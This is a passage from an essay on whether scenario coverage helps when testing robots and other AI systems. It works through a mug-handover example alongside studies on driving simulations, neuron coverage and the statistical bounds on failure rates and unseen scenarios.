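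A response model puts the reaction back into the simulation. For example, the chance of a withdrawal could rise with the gripper's speed and fall with its distance. The overall drop rates then account for the withdrawals each arm provokes, but they are only as accurate as the model. In the example, the slow arm is better if the fast one provokes withdrawals in more than about 3% of handovers. If the model was fitted to people who had worked with slow robots, its prediction for a fast one is an extrapolation, and the tester may not know whether the true figure is 3% or 10%.

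Testers can also let people behave freely and count the interactions that occur. This needs no model of how people react, but it needs many volunteers, who have to be kept safe, probably by using lukewarm water instead of hot tea. In 1,000 handovers, there would be about 20 withdrawals with the slow arm and about 100 with the fast one. The estimate for the slow arm would therefore be less precise, and its coverage would probably be lower on a finer grid of withdrawal speeds and distances. Riskier behaviour can also lower coverage if it ends tests early, as in Franco-Vivo's driving simulation.

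It makes sense to test the mug robot in two parts. In free handovers with volunteers, the tester measures how often each arm provokes a withdrawal, which takes fewer people than measuring the drops that follow. In scripted withdrawals, the tester measures how often each arm then drops the mug. Multiplying the two rates gives the rate of drops caused by withdrawals, provided that the scripted movement resembles the real one. A colleague who pulls back on cue may do it smoothly, while a startled person jerks their hand away and knocks the mug. The tester can check the resemblance by comparing the speed and onset of the withdrawals in both parts.

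## Does higher coverage find more failures?

Each dimension that a tester adds, such as glare or the speed of a withdrawal, makes the grid larger, so full coverage takes more tests. The extra testing would be easier to justify if suites with higher coverage found more failures than other suites of the same size. Researchers seem to have checked this directly only a few times, on simulated cars, and using coverage to guide the tests made little difference.

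### Planting defects and counting how many the tests find

Testers don't know how many faults a robot has, so they can't tell what fraction their tests have found. Experimenters avoid this problem by planting a known number of faults, called seeded faults, and usually test with one in the program at a time. They compare a test generator that favours situations the suite has not yet covered with one that chooses at random. Both generators get the same budget of episodes or computing time, and the experimenters count how many seeded faults each one exposes.

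The robot may also fail without any seeded faults, so a crash during the experiment does not prove that a test exposed one. To account for this, researchers usually run the same situations with and without the fault and count the extra crashes.

*Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (Hawkins and Alexander, 2019) used MASON, a Java library for simulating interacting agents, to build a simple road network. The car had to reach a target without hitting parked or moving cars, leaving the road or crossing the centre line. The grid's three dimensions were the target's distance from the start, from the previous junction and from the nearest obstacle. Each dimension had six levels, which made 216 cells.

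The experiment used only seven of the 20 faults written for it, all of them easy to trigger. One halved the range at which the car looked for road markings, and another stopped it from turning towards its next waypoint while overtaking. The coverage-guided generator produced 20,000 random maps and simulated only those that fell into an empty cell, running each once per fault. The random generator simulated every map it produced until it had used the same computing time. The table shows the results over five repetitions.

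| | Guided by coverage | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Maps simulated | about 170 | 218 |
| Cells covered | about 80% | 36% |
| Seeded faults found | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Faults found per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |
| Maps that exposed all seven faults | about 27% | about 20% |

Coverage more than doubled, but the number of faults found stayed the same. Hawkins and Alexander report a very slight advantage for coverage because each map exposed more faults. This may be partly because the grid required some distant targets, and a longer drive gives the car more chances to crash. The largest gains, 16 percentage points each, were for the two faults that occur only during overtaking. The random generator's maps took less time to simulate, so it ran more of them. Multiplying maps by faults per map gives about 980 detections for the random generator and 860 for the grid-based one.

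In further runs with coverage between 38% and 68%, differences in coverage explained only 17% of the variation in how often runs found a fault. The measurements were also noisy. About a third of runs had an accident even without a seeded fault, and the program counted such an accident as a detection of the seeded fault if the faulty code had run. Seven harmless faults could therefore have produced about 2.3 false detections per map. Hawkins and Alexander suspect that their faults were too easy to find, and expect coverage to help more with mature software and faults that depend on several conditions.

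### Milder faults at a road junction

*Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Tahir and Alexander, 2021) made a similar comparison in CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator. The test car approached a T-junction where another car crossed its path. The situations combined 12 pairs of routes with eight weather and road conditions, such as fog and friction, each set to one of six levels. The coverage-guided generator was more likely to choose levels that had rarely appeared in earlier runs. The table shows the number of crashes in 100 runs.

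| Seeded fault | Guided by coverage | Random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| The car ignores objects unless it is 95% sure they are cars | 58 | 69 |
| The car ignores vehicles away from the centre of the image | 51 | 54 |
| The car brakes only when the other vehicle is very close | 37 | 40 |

Both generators exposed all three faults. After subtracting the 30 crashes that happened anyway, the coverage-guided generator had 28, 21 and 7 crashes, and the random one had 39, 24 and 10. The largest difference, 58 against 69 crashes before the subtraction, could easily be chance.

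In *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, Proma and Alexander (2023) thought subtler faults would favour coverage. They kept the same simulator, junction and test framework but made each fault milder.

| Setting | Normal | Tahir and Alexander's fault | Proma and Alexander's fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence needed to detect a car | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
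| Part of the image in which a car counts as a hazard | 0.02–0.98 | 0.3–0.6 | 0.2–0.8 |
| Distance at which the car brakes | 2.5 m | 1 m | 1.5 m |

Random generation again did as well or better. With the braking fault, the coverage-guided runs had 27 failures, fewer than without any fault. Braking later should not make a car safer, so chance probably affected these counts about as much as the fault did. Proma and Alexander do not clearly state how many runs they used for each fault, which makes the differences hard to judge. They conclude that at least this implementation of situation coverage has no advantage over random generation.

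No later study appears to have repeated the comparison. The mine-drone tests by Proma and colleagues detected all three seeded faults, but the study did not compare them with randomly generated tests.

### What the two generators had in common

In each comparison, the random generator and the coverage-guided one drew from the same defined space. Both therefore benefited from someone's earlier decision to include fog, parked cars and conflicting routes. The experiments tested whether guiding generation by coverage helps, but not whether defining the dimensions helps.

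To test whether higher coverage finds more failures, the comparison would need a tester without a list. That tester might run something like suite A, where every episode is in the same cell. A tester who draws cells at random from the mug grid will combine an oily mug with a withdrawal about once in 12 episodes.

Random draws also cover a small space quickly. With 12 pairs of routes and 100 runs, the chance of missing at least one pair is only about 0.2%. Tahir and Alexander's generator counted each condition separately, and by that measure random selection would also reach nearly full coverage. Neither generator could cover all 12 × 6⁸ (about 20 million) combinations.

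This does not explain Hawkins and Alexander's result, since their random generator left 64% of the cells empty and still found every fault. Their faults must have shown up in many different cells. The same is probably true of a fault that makes a car need too much confidence to detect another vehicle. These faults are poor stand-ins for one that appears only when a mug is oily, the person withdraws and the sun is low.

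*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) compares spreading tests evenly over categories with sampling them from normal use, and works out when each is better for automated driving. If failures occur in only one category, spreading tests evenly is better when that category makes up a smaller share of normal use than of the evenly spread tests. In the earlier mug example, oily mugs with a withdrawal made up 0.2% of use but 8.3% of the grid, so 1,000 episodes would include about 2 of them if sampled from use and about 83 if spread evenly.

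A sample from real use is better at finding faults in common conditions. Suppose half of all real handovers involve a dry mug, a person on cue and bright light, and the policy fails in 1% of those handovers. A sample of 1,000 from real use would contain about five of these failures. An evenly spread suite would have 28 episodes under these conditions and would probably reveal none of the failures.

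### Earlier results on code and neural networks

Software engineers had a similar debate about code coverage. In 2014, Inozemtseva and Holmes compared 31,000 test suites for five Java systems. Larger suites tend to run more code and find more faults, so coverage can seem to predict fault detection even if it predicts nothing beyond what suite size does. *Silent Success* (2026) recounts that when they compared suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and fault detection was low to moderate. In effect, they seeded faults in bulk by using *mutants*, copies of a program that each have one small automatic change.

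*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) repeated the study with tests written by 11 language models and added real bugs. The correlation between coverage and bugs found was typically below 0.2 among suites from a single model. It was much higher between models, reaching 0.86 for branch coverage, so coverage helped identify which models wrote better tests.

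Higher coverage went with better bug detection only when the models wrote their tests from correct code. Faulty code could lead a model to write a test that accepted the fault, and coverage was then only weakly related to bug detection. Similarly, if a robot tester's success criterion ignores a late slip, the tester can cover the right cell and still record a success when the mug falls.

Covering combinations of input levels is closer to the mug grid than covering lines of code is. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) examined measures for test suites that cover such combinations. One measure applies mutation to the list of inputs and their levels. Its correlation with fault detection averaged nearly 0.5, but was above 0.9 in one test scenario and zero in another, which had only six suites.

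*Neuron coverage*, introduced in 2017, is the share of a neural network's units that become active during testing. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) modified existing programs for generating difficult inputs so that they also raised neuron coverage. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, they reported that higher coverage did not lead to better defect detection. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a comparison in which generating inputs to raise coverage uncovered fewer defects than using the network's gradients to find inputs it gets wrong.

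One explanation is that the uniformity hypothesis, the assumption that one input can stand for its neighbours, fails. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) points out that adversarial inputs break it, because they contain tiny changes that make the network give a different answer.

Researchers still disagree about newer measures. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) proposed one based on the joint activity of whole layers and reported that it correlated substantially with the ability to reveal defects. A 2026 review, *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, objects that the score can depend on the order of the tests and questions how the original study ranked its test suites. These results are only indirect evidence about scenario coverage, which counts conditions in the world, such as oil and glare, rather than activity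 inside the network.

### Comparing a small suite with the complete set

*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) measured how many failures a small suite misses. The study tested models that answer written questions about photographs; it did not test robots. Wan and Wang altered each photograph in five ways, such as blurring it, and each question in five ways, such as adding typing errors, at four strengths each. This gave 20 changes to the image, 20 to the text and 400 combinations of the two. They ran all 440 for 1,500 questions on four models and collected about 2.6 million answers. They could then use these answers to replay any smaller suite and check what it would have missed.

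The model Qwen2.5-VL answered 540 questions correctly both in their original form and with each change applied alone. Of these, 155 failed under at least one combination of changes, although only 0.5% of the combined tests failed. Wan and Wang then replayed the 25 combinations that pair each kind of image change with each kind of text change at full strength. By their percentages, 448 questions passed all 25, and 63 of those (14%) failed under another combination. For Qwen3-VL, the figure was 11%.

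Wan and Wang also compared ways of choosing 25 combinations. The table shows the share of vulnerable questions that each one found.

| Choice of combinations | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Covering array for all pairs of levels | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from other models' failures | 80% | 80% |

Here, unlike in the driving experiments, choosing tests by coverage found more failures than choosing at random. Part of the advantage may come from how the replay handled duplicates, which made up about two fifths of the library, for example because a random edit left a short question unchanged. When the array contained a duplicate, the program skipped it and eventually filled the gap with a high-strength combination. Choosing by strength or past failures worked better than covering all the pairs. Liao and colleagues' adaptive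 choice of robot trials also beat random choice, although their goal was to predict scores, not to find failures.

The results may not carry over directly to robots. About 90% of the Qwen failures recurred when Wan and Wang reran them, but it may take several episodes to tell whether a robot's failure is repeatable.

### Coverage as a record of what the tests left out

Defenders of coverage can accept these results and still want testers to report it. De Gelder and colleagues point out that the number of failures found cannot replace coverage, because nobody knows how many failures there are in total. A coverage report does not give that total either, but it can show that nobody tested the robot with an oily mug in glare, and the customer can then ask for that test.

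Proma and Alexander object that a search for the worst failures may find many of them but gives little basis for claiming that the testing was thorough. Hawkins and Alexander advise against relying on any single coverage criterion, and more strongly against using coverage alone to generate tests.

Tahir and Alexander argue that even coverage makes the failure rate for each situation more trustworthy. Their random generator tested some pairs of routes so rarely that the measured failure rate was 100%. With an even spread, each of the 12 pairs gets about eight of the 100 runs. If the true failure rate is 30%, the standard error is then about 16 percentage points, compared with 26 for a pair that gets only three runs. Eight runs are still too few to identify the most dangerous routes unless the differences are large.

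This defence is more modest than the claim that a suite with 90% coverage will find more failures than one with 60%. I still accept it for the mug robot, where it is useful to know which cells are empty even if the percentage predicts little.

### An experiment on learned policies

A decisive experiment would use learned robot policies and the failures they already have. Faults are hard to seed in a neural network because no line of code controls what the robot does when someone withdraws. An experimenter could leave oily mugs out of the training data, but would then be testing for a weakness they had chosen in advance.

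Four testers would get the same amount of robot time, including the time to set up each scene. The first would test as laboratories usually do, without a list of dimensions. The second would draw conditions at random from a list, the third would use the same list but choose conditions to fill gaps in coverage, and the fourth would search for failures. Comparing the first two would show how much the list helps, and comparing the second and third would show how much choosing conditions to fill gaps helps.

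The scenario space has to be too large for random selection to cover. Ten dimensions with four levels each make over a million cells, so 1,000 episodes could reach at most 0.1% of them. Random selection would still cover practically every pair of levels, so the third tester would have to aim for combinations of four or five levels, or all four testers would need to run far fewer episodes.

The experimenters could estimate what each tester missed by pooling the failures from all four with those from a much larger set of simulated episodes. They would repeat each failure to check that it was not a fluke. Someone who did not know which tester had found each failure would group them by cause, so that 50 drops of the same oily mug would not count as 50 discoveries. The comparison would need several policies and tasks, and enough repetitions to distinguish a small advantage from luck.

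The pooled episodes would also allow a version of Inozemtseva and Holmes's study. The experimenters could draw thousands of suites of 100 episodes from the pool and check whether those with higher coverage contained more kinds of failure. Liao and colleagues' 2,331 physical trials would be an easy place to start, although their space is fairly small, with only three dimensions.

If filling gaps found more kinds of failure than random selection from the same list, testers would have good reason to use coverage to choose episodes. If the two methods did equally well and both beat the tester without a list, testers could put their effort into the list and choose episodes at random.

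## How many trials are enough, and what remains untested

After listing the dimensions, the tester still has to decide how many times to run each cell. With a fixed budget, each added cell leaves fewer trials for the others. If the mug robot completes about 1,000 handovers without a drop, the formula for a run without failures supports a weaker conclusion about each cell as the number of cells grows.

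| Cells tested | Episodes in each | Upper bound on each cell's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 333 | 0.9% |
| 12 | 83 | 3.5% |
| 50 | 20 | 14% |
| 200 | 5 | 45% |

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate in one cell is below 1%, the tester needs 299 episodes without a failure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. Doing this in all 216 cells takes 216 × 299 = 64,584 episodes. At one handover a minute, the robot would have to run day and night for almost 45 days without dropping a mug. Allowing one drop per cell raises the number of episodes needed in each to 473.

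### Assumptions that save episodes

A tester can pool results from different cells through a surrogate model. If each level adds a fixed amount to the failure rate, the model has only 11 numbers to estimate, one for the baseline and one for each of the 10 other levels. The tester must then assume that conditions do not interact in ways the model leaves out. Suppose the robot always drops the mug when the mug is oily and the person withdraws, and never otherwise. An additive model fitted to episodes spread evenly over the grid would predict a 50% failure rate for this combination, and 25% for a dry mug when the person withdraws, where the true rate is zero. For a dry mug that the person takes on cue, it would predict −8%. A failure rate can't be negative, so the tester could at least tell from this prediction that the model is wrong.

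The tester can also bound the average failure rate for each pair of levels instead of the rate for each cell. Each pair of a friction level and a timing level covers 18 cells, and no other pair covers fewer. If the tester spreads 3,588 episodes evenly over the grid, every pair gets at least 299 of them. This takes about an eighteenth of the episodes needed to run 299 in every cell, but it assumes that the other conditions make little difference within a pair. A single cell that fails 17% of the time adds 0.17/18, or about 0.9 percentage points, to the average for its pair, so the pair could still meet the 1% limit.

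Another option is to run 299 episodes only in the cells where a failure could injure someone. If a hazard analysis picks out the 18 cells with an oily mug and a withdrawal, this takes 5,382 episodes, and a budget of 1,000 is enough for only three of them. The tester also has to trust that the analysis found all the severe cells, and accept weak evidence about the rest.

### How random draws fill the grid

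A tester who draws cells at random, each with the same probability, does not need a plan to reach most of them. After n draws from K cells, the expected share of cells reached is

1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ.

For the mug grid, 216 random draws reach about 63% of the cells and 1,000 draws reach about 99%. The last few cells take the longest. When k cells are still empty, the next draw fills one of them with probability k/216, so filling one takes 216/k draws on average. Reaching every cell therefore takes an average of 216 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/216), or about 1,286 draws. The final cell alone takes 216 draws on average, so it makes sense to set up the last missing cells deliberately instead of continuing to draw at random. Random draws also spread episodes unevenly, and after 1,000 draws about 12 cells would have one episode or none.

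Real handovers fill the grid far more slowly because some conditions are much more common than others. Suppose the robot's use is distributed as follows, with each dimension independent of the others.

| Dimension | Share of handovers |
|---|---|
| Friction | dry 80%, damp 15%, oily 5% |
| Mass | medium 80%, low 10%, high 10% |
| Timing | on cue 80%, early 8%, late 8%, withdraws 4% |
| Light | bright 85%, dim 10%, glare 5% |
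| Bystander | absent 92%, crossing 8% |

The cell "dry, medium mass, on cue, bright, no bystander" then makes up 40% of all handovers. A random sample of 1,000 handovers would cover only about 74 of the 216 cells (34%). A heavy, oily mug in glare, with a bystander crossing and a person who withdraws, would occur once in 1.25 million handovers. Rare cells like this one account for almost all of the time needed to fill the whole grid.

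### From cells to an overall failure rate

A tester who knows how often each cell occurs can combine the results into one figure. Let wᵢ be the share of use in cell i and pᵢ the failure rate there. The exposure-weighted failure rate is

R = Σ wᵢpᵢ.

The tester estimates each pᵢ by the share of failures among the nᵢ episodes in that cell. If the episodes are independent, the variance of the estimate of R is

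Σ wᵢ²pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ.

Because the formula squares the share of use, a poor estimate for a rare cell hardly affects the total. For a given number of episodes, the variance is smallest when nᵢ is proportional to wᵢ√(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)). The robot that fails with 1% of dry mugs, 5% of damp ones and 30% of oily ones has an overall failure rate of 3.05% in the home described above. With 1,000 episodes divided in proportion to use, the standard error is 0.51 percentage points. With the best split of 589 dry, 242 damp and 169 oily, it falls to 0.43. The gain is fairly small, and the tester has to know the failure rates roughly in advance to get it.

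The variance formula is useless when nothing has failed, since putting in zero for every pᵢ gives a variance of zero. The tester can instead find the highest overall failure rate that would still produce no failures at least 5% of the time. That rate depends heavily on how the episodes were distributed across scenarios.

| Episodes, all successful | Upper bound on the overall failure rate |
|---|---|
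| 1,000 sampled from real use | 0.3% |
| 1,080, with 5 in each of the 216 cells | 18% |
| 1,000 in the most common cell | 60% |

In the last row, the tester knows that the robot fails in at most 0.3% of the handovers in a cell that holds 40% of use. The robot could still fail in every handover outside that cell, so the bound on its overall failure rate is 0.4 × 0.003 + 0.6 × 1, or just over 60%. With five episodes in every cell, the worst case is that the robot fails 45% of the time in the common cell and never elsewhere, which gives an overall failure rate of 40% of 45%, or 18%. Another 294 episodes without a failure in the common cell would lower this bound to about 3.4%. A tester who covers the whole grid can therefore learn little about overall reliability without adding repeats where the robot spends most of its time.

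### When an average hides a dangerous cell

The exposure-weighted rate counts a cracked mug and a scald equally. To distinguish them, the tester can give each cell a severity sᵢ and calculate Σ wᵢpᵢsᵢ, the expected harm per handover. Suppose a drop normally has a severity of 1, but has a severity of 50 when the mug is oily and the person withdraws, a combination that makes up 0.2% of use.

| | Robot X | Robot Y |
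|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in ordinary handovers | 1% | 0.1% |
| Failure rate with an oily mug and a withdrawal | 1% | 10% |
| Overall failure rate | 1.0% | 0.12% |
| Expected harm per handover | 0.011 | 0.011 |

Robot Y has a much lower overall failure rate and the same expected harm, but it drops the mug on one in ten people who pull back when the mug is oily. Averaging lets many harmless successes offset this concentrated danger. Raising the severity of a scald from 50 to 500 would expose the difference, but there is no obvious way to decide how many broken mugs equal one scald. Setting a separate failure limit for each severe cell avoids that comparison, but a 1% limit requires 299 episodes without a failure in each cell.

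### Claims about many cells at once

A 95% bound can be wrong up to 5% of the time, and a tester who calculates 216 of them has 216 chances of an error. Whether the tester should correct for this depends on what they are claiming.

Suppose all 64,584 episodes must succeed before the tester claims that every cell has a failure rate below 1%. If that claim is false, at least one cell has a failure rate of 1% or more. That cell has at most a 5% chance of passing all 299 of its episodes, so the tester has at most a 5% chance of making a false claim, and no correction for the number of cells is necessary.

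But if the tester runs the same episodes and then lists the cells that passed, some may be on the list by luck. If all 216 cells had a true failure rate of 1%, about 11 would pass by luck, and every entry on the list would be wrong. The usual remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the permitted 5% by the number of cells. Each cell then needs 833 clean episodes instead of 299, and the grid needs almost 180,000. Grouping the cells in advance, for example into the 12 pairs of friction and timing, greatly reduces the number of episodes the correction requires.

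Some cells will also look like trouble spots by chance. If the robot fails 10% of the time everywhere and the tester runs five episodes per cell, about two of the 216 cells will show three or more failures. A developer should rerun such cells with fresh episodes before collecting training data for them.

### Placing repeats where the results vary

*JustRUA* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) compares many designs for a robot controlled by GPT-6 Astra, using RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 tasks, each scored from 0 to 100. The official evaluation runs every task on 50 layouts, and these 2,100 episodes were too expensive to repeat for every design. A single episode per task was too unreliable. In eight attempts at swapping two T-shaped blocks, for example, the standard configuration scored 0 four times and 100 four times.

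The team therefore first ran a pilot of the standard configuration on eight layouts of every task at each of two reasoning settings. They then picked the tasks on which the robot sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed in the pilot and on which a partial result scores at most 50. These 23 tasks accounted for about 95% of the variance that individual tasks contributed to the overall score. In the final set, the robot attempts each of these tasks on four layouts and each of the other 19 on one, for a total of 23 × 4 + 19 = 111 episodes.

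To measure stability, Wang and colleagues repeatedly redrew scores from the pilot and recalculated the overall result, a method called the bootstrap.

| Evaluation | Episodes | Standard deviation of the overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Every task once | 42 | 4.8 points |
| Extra repeats on the 23 variable tasks | 111 | 2.6 points |
| Every task four times | 168 | 2.4 points |

The result roughly matches the variance formula. Four runs divide 95% of the variance by four and leave the other 5% unchanged, so the formula gives 4.8 × √(0.95/4 + 0.05) ≈ 2.6. Spreading episodes evenly would take about 143 for the same precision, so the uneven spread saves about 32 per design. The pilot took 672 episodes, so the method reduces the total only for a team that compares many designs or needs the pilot anyway.

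The official control program scored 29.7 on the small set, close to its 29.0 on all 2,100 episodes. But the team used the same pilot to choose the tasks and to estimate the score's stability, so the estimate of 2.6 points is probably a little optimistic. They also ran each design only once. If two designs' scores varied independently, their difference would have a standard deviation of about 3.7 points. The final design's gain from 29.7 to 50.3 is far larger than that, but a difference such as 38.0 against 37.0 means little. Comparisons should be somewhat more precise than this because every design ran on the same layouts.

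This way of allocating repeats is meant for estimating an average score. A task on which the robot always succeeded in the pilot gets one episode, even if a new design has made the robot unreliable on it. For the mug robot, a cell with no drops in a small pilot would get few repeats, even though a scald may occur there in rare cases.

### How often something new will turn up

So far the tester has known which cells exist. Suppose instead that the tester logs 500 handovers in real kitchens and sorts them into types as they occur. Of these types, 40 appear exactly once. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, puts the chance that the next handover is of an unseen type at

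(types seen exactly once)/(episodes) = 40/500 = 8%.

Of the 500 handovers, 40 were of a type that appeared only once, so each of those would have been new had it come last. If the handovers are independent and the next one comes from the same pattern of use, it has about an 8% chance of being a new type.

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) put the estimate's worst-case mean squared error between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n, where n is the number of episodes. With 500 episodes, the typical error in the worst case is about 3.5 percentage points, so if the estimate is 8%, the true value could easily be 5% or 11%.

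The robot may still succeed in handovers of an unseen type. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) splits overall accuracy into the part from well-supported conditions and the part from the rest. If the robot succeeds in 97% of handovers of known types and unseen types make up 8% of use, its overall success rate is between 89% (0.92 × 97%), if it fails in every unseen type, and 97%, if it always succeeds in them. The paper also proposes weighting the unsupported part by risk, so that an unseen type with hot tea counts for more than one with an empty mug.

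Pal and colleagues count a condition as unsupported if it has too few examples, not only if it has none. In recordings of human movement from body-worn sensors, they found that about 95% of the data fell in conditions with fewer than five examples when they divided the conditions finely. They found the same share for the diagnoses in 275 hospital admissions. In both results, they set each condition's probability to its share of the data, which gives unseen conditions a probability of zero. The 95% therefore includes only conditions that appear in the data at least once but fewer than five times.

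Repeated conditions can make the Good–Turing estimate much too low. If every family in the log does each unusual handover twice in a row, no type of handover appears exactly once and the estimate is zero, although the next family may do something new. The tester should count each family's run of similar handovers once, or estimate how often a new family adds a new type of handover.

### Deciding when to stop looking for new failures

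A developer may care more about new ways to fail than about new conditions. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, bound the chance that the next episode shows a kind of failure the tester has not yet seen. The tester can check the bound after every episode and stop testing when it is low enough.

The method resembles the running total that Snyder and colleagues use to compare policies. To test whether the chance of a new kind of failure is still at least 5%, the tester starts with a total of 1 and multiplies it after each episode by

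1 + λ(0.05 − new),

where "new" is 1 if the episode shows a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and λ is a number from 0 to 1. With λ = 0.5, an episode with nothing new multiplies the total by 1.025 and a new kind of failure multiplies it by 0.525. Without any new kinds of failure, the total passes 20 after 122 episodes, and the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the chance is below 5%. With λ = 1, this takes only 62 episodes, but one new kind of failure divides the total by 20.

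Early tests usually reveal many new failures, which would keep such a total low for a long time. Li and colleagues therefore average over totals that start at different episodes and use different values of λ. Their proof relies on the chance of a new kind of failure only falling as the tester sees more kinds. It also assumes that the system and its use stay the same. The tester can still sample tasks differently from real use if they correct for the difference with importance weights. The guarantee covers repeated checks of one bound over time, so a tester who keeps a separate bound for each of 216 cells must still correct for the number of cells.

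The method can require many episodes. The team replayed about 5,000 sessions of software-writing agents, whose failures fell into 538 kinds, and needed 3,045 sessions on average to bring the bound below 10%. When a language model did most of the labelling, people had to check only 896 sessions, but the method needed 8,943 in total. Running more sessions to reduce human labelling suits software, where sessions are cheap to run, but not a physical robot, where an episode usually costs more to run than to label. A robot with fewer ways to fail should need fewer episodes.

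### Collecting until the list seems complete

Developers of automated vehicles have a similar problem with lists of traffic situations. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) treats it as a *coupon collector's problem*, the problem of working out how many random purchases it takes to complete a set of collectable pictures. The 1,286 draws for the mug grid come from the simplest case, in which all the pictures are equally common.

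Traffic situations are not equally common, so the method uses simulation.

1. The analyst sorts recorded driving into types such as "lane change" and calculates how often each occurs.
2. The analyst adds an imaginary type that nobody has seen, with a chosen probability such as 0.001, and scales the others down to make room for it.
3. A program draws types at random until it has seen every one, including the imaginary type, and repeats this many times.
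4. The analyst finds the number of draws that was enough in 95% of the repetitions.

If the recordings contain more situations than this and no new type has turned up, the analyst concludes with 95% confidence that no unseen type is as common as the imaginary one. When the imaginary type had a probability of 0.001, the method required 2,991 situations for 15 known types and 3,001 for 45. Both are close to 3/0.001 because the result depends on the wait for the rarest type, which reduces the calculation to the rule of three. At a probability of 0.00001, the same reasoning gives about 299,600 situations. Hauer and colleagues' results match this figure for two of the four sets of types they tested, but are about 333,000 for the other two, which looks like an error in the simulation.

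The method can require more situations than necessary when some known types are rare. One of the four sets had 15 very common or fairly rare types and 15 with probabilities of 0.0001 to 0.0005, and it needed about 46,000 situations even for an imaginary type with a probability of 0.001. Most of those situations are needed to see the known rare types again, which tells the analyst nothing about unknown ones. The method can also require too few situations, because it adds only one imaginary type. If 20 unseen types each had a probability of 0.0001, a sample of 30,000 would have a 95% chance of containing any particular one but only about a 36% chance of containing all 20. A 95% chance of finding them all would require about 60,000 situations.

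Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, applied the method to HighD, the motorway recordings that de Gelder and colleagues also used. A neural network sorted the situations into categories, and the team varied how many it could use. For an imaginary type with a probability of 0.001, they needed these numbers of situations:

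| Categories | Situations needed |
|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 |
| 128 | 29,986 |
| 253 | 35,773 |

Roßberg and colleagues had 9,841 situations in their training data, enough for 64 categories but not for 128. The same recordings can therefore count as complete or incomplete depending on how finely the analyst divides them, and the team had no reliable measure for choosing the right number of categories. Their result is compatible with the earlier finding that the number of types does not matter, although they say the two contradict each other. Finer categories include rarer ones, and rare known types also raised the requirement in the earlier paper.

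Their figures also do not describe ordinary traffic, because they balanced the data so that left lane changes, right lane changes and staying in lane were about equally frequent. The method treats each category's frequency in the data as its probability on the road, so the conclusion about unseen types holds only for traffic with that unusual mixture.

Both studies assume that samples are independent and drawn from the kind of driving being assessed. Hauer and colleagues warn that an analyst who keeps recording in flat country is unlikely to find situations common in the mountains. Similarly, a robot recorded only in office kitchens may stop encountering new types of scenario long before it encounters a child. Practitioners have not settled on any of these methods. In interviews for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies that develop automated driving, participants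 described ways to keep adding scenarios but no established way to decide when they had enough.

### Conditions that nobody recorded

All these methods count types, and a type is a combination of things that the log records. If the log does not record which way the mug's handle points, a handover with the handle turned away gets the same label as one with the handle towards the person. The first handover with the handle turned away then does not count as a new type, so it raises neither the Good–Turing estimate nor the number of missing coupons. Running more episodes does not help, because the log will still omit the handle's direction.

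Pal and colleagues point out that merging conditions can only make the data look better supported, so the estimate is a lower bound for any finer description. Suppose that, among the 500 logged handovers, 30 types appeared exactly twice. The tester checks the handle's direction on the video and finds that it differed within 15 of those pairs, so each of the 15 splits into two types seen once. There are now at least 70 types seen once, and the estimate rises from 8% to at least 14%, although the robot's use has not changed. Recording more detail does not lead to a true value either, because if the log described every handover down to the millimetre, each would be unique and the estimate would be 100%. The tester has to decide which differences matter, as with any grid.

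The motorway study has the same limit. Its neural network received the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles over three seconds, so dividing those movements into more categories would never have produced one for rain. *scenario.center* (Schuldes, Glasmacher and Eckstein, 2024), which describes a database of traffic scenarios, therefore has separate quality criteria for the completeness of the concepts used to describe traffic and the coverage of scenarios in the database.

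A failure can reveal a dimension that the tester did not record. In Li and colleagues' method, the tester may count a failure as new if no existing fix would have prevented it. If the robot closes its gripper on the shadow of the mug's handle, that is a new kind of failure even if the log has no entry for shadows. But a condition must occur in the episodes before it can cause a failure. If the laboratory always sets the mug down with its handle to the right, the episodes can't reveal failures caused by other handle positions.

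Repeats in the same cell also help if the tester spreads them over several days and rooms. If the success rate varies between sessions by more than chance allows, something the log does not record is probably affecting the robot. The shirt-folding robot, for example, did much worse after its laboratory was reorganised. The cause was not clear from the drop alone, but a tester who keeps the video and sensor data can look for it and add the missing dimension to the records of earlier episodes.

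## How to report a coverage claim

A customer thinking of buying the mug robot may see only a line in a brochure, such as "95% scenario coverage" or "20,000 test cases". They won't see the tester's video and sensor data.

On the mug grid, 95% coverage could mean 205 of the 216 cells or 85 of the 89 pairs of levels. If it means cells, the 11 missing ones could all be among the 18 in which the mug is oily and the person withdraws. The count of cases is just as hard to interpret, since 20,000 cases could be physical handovers, simulated ones or written questions about photographs.

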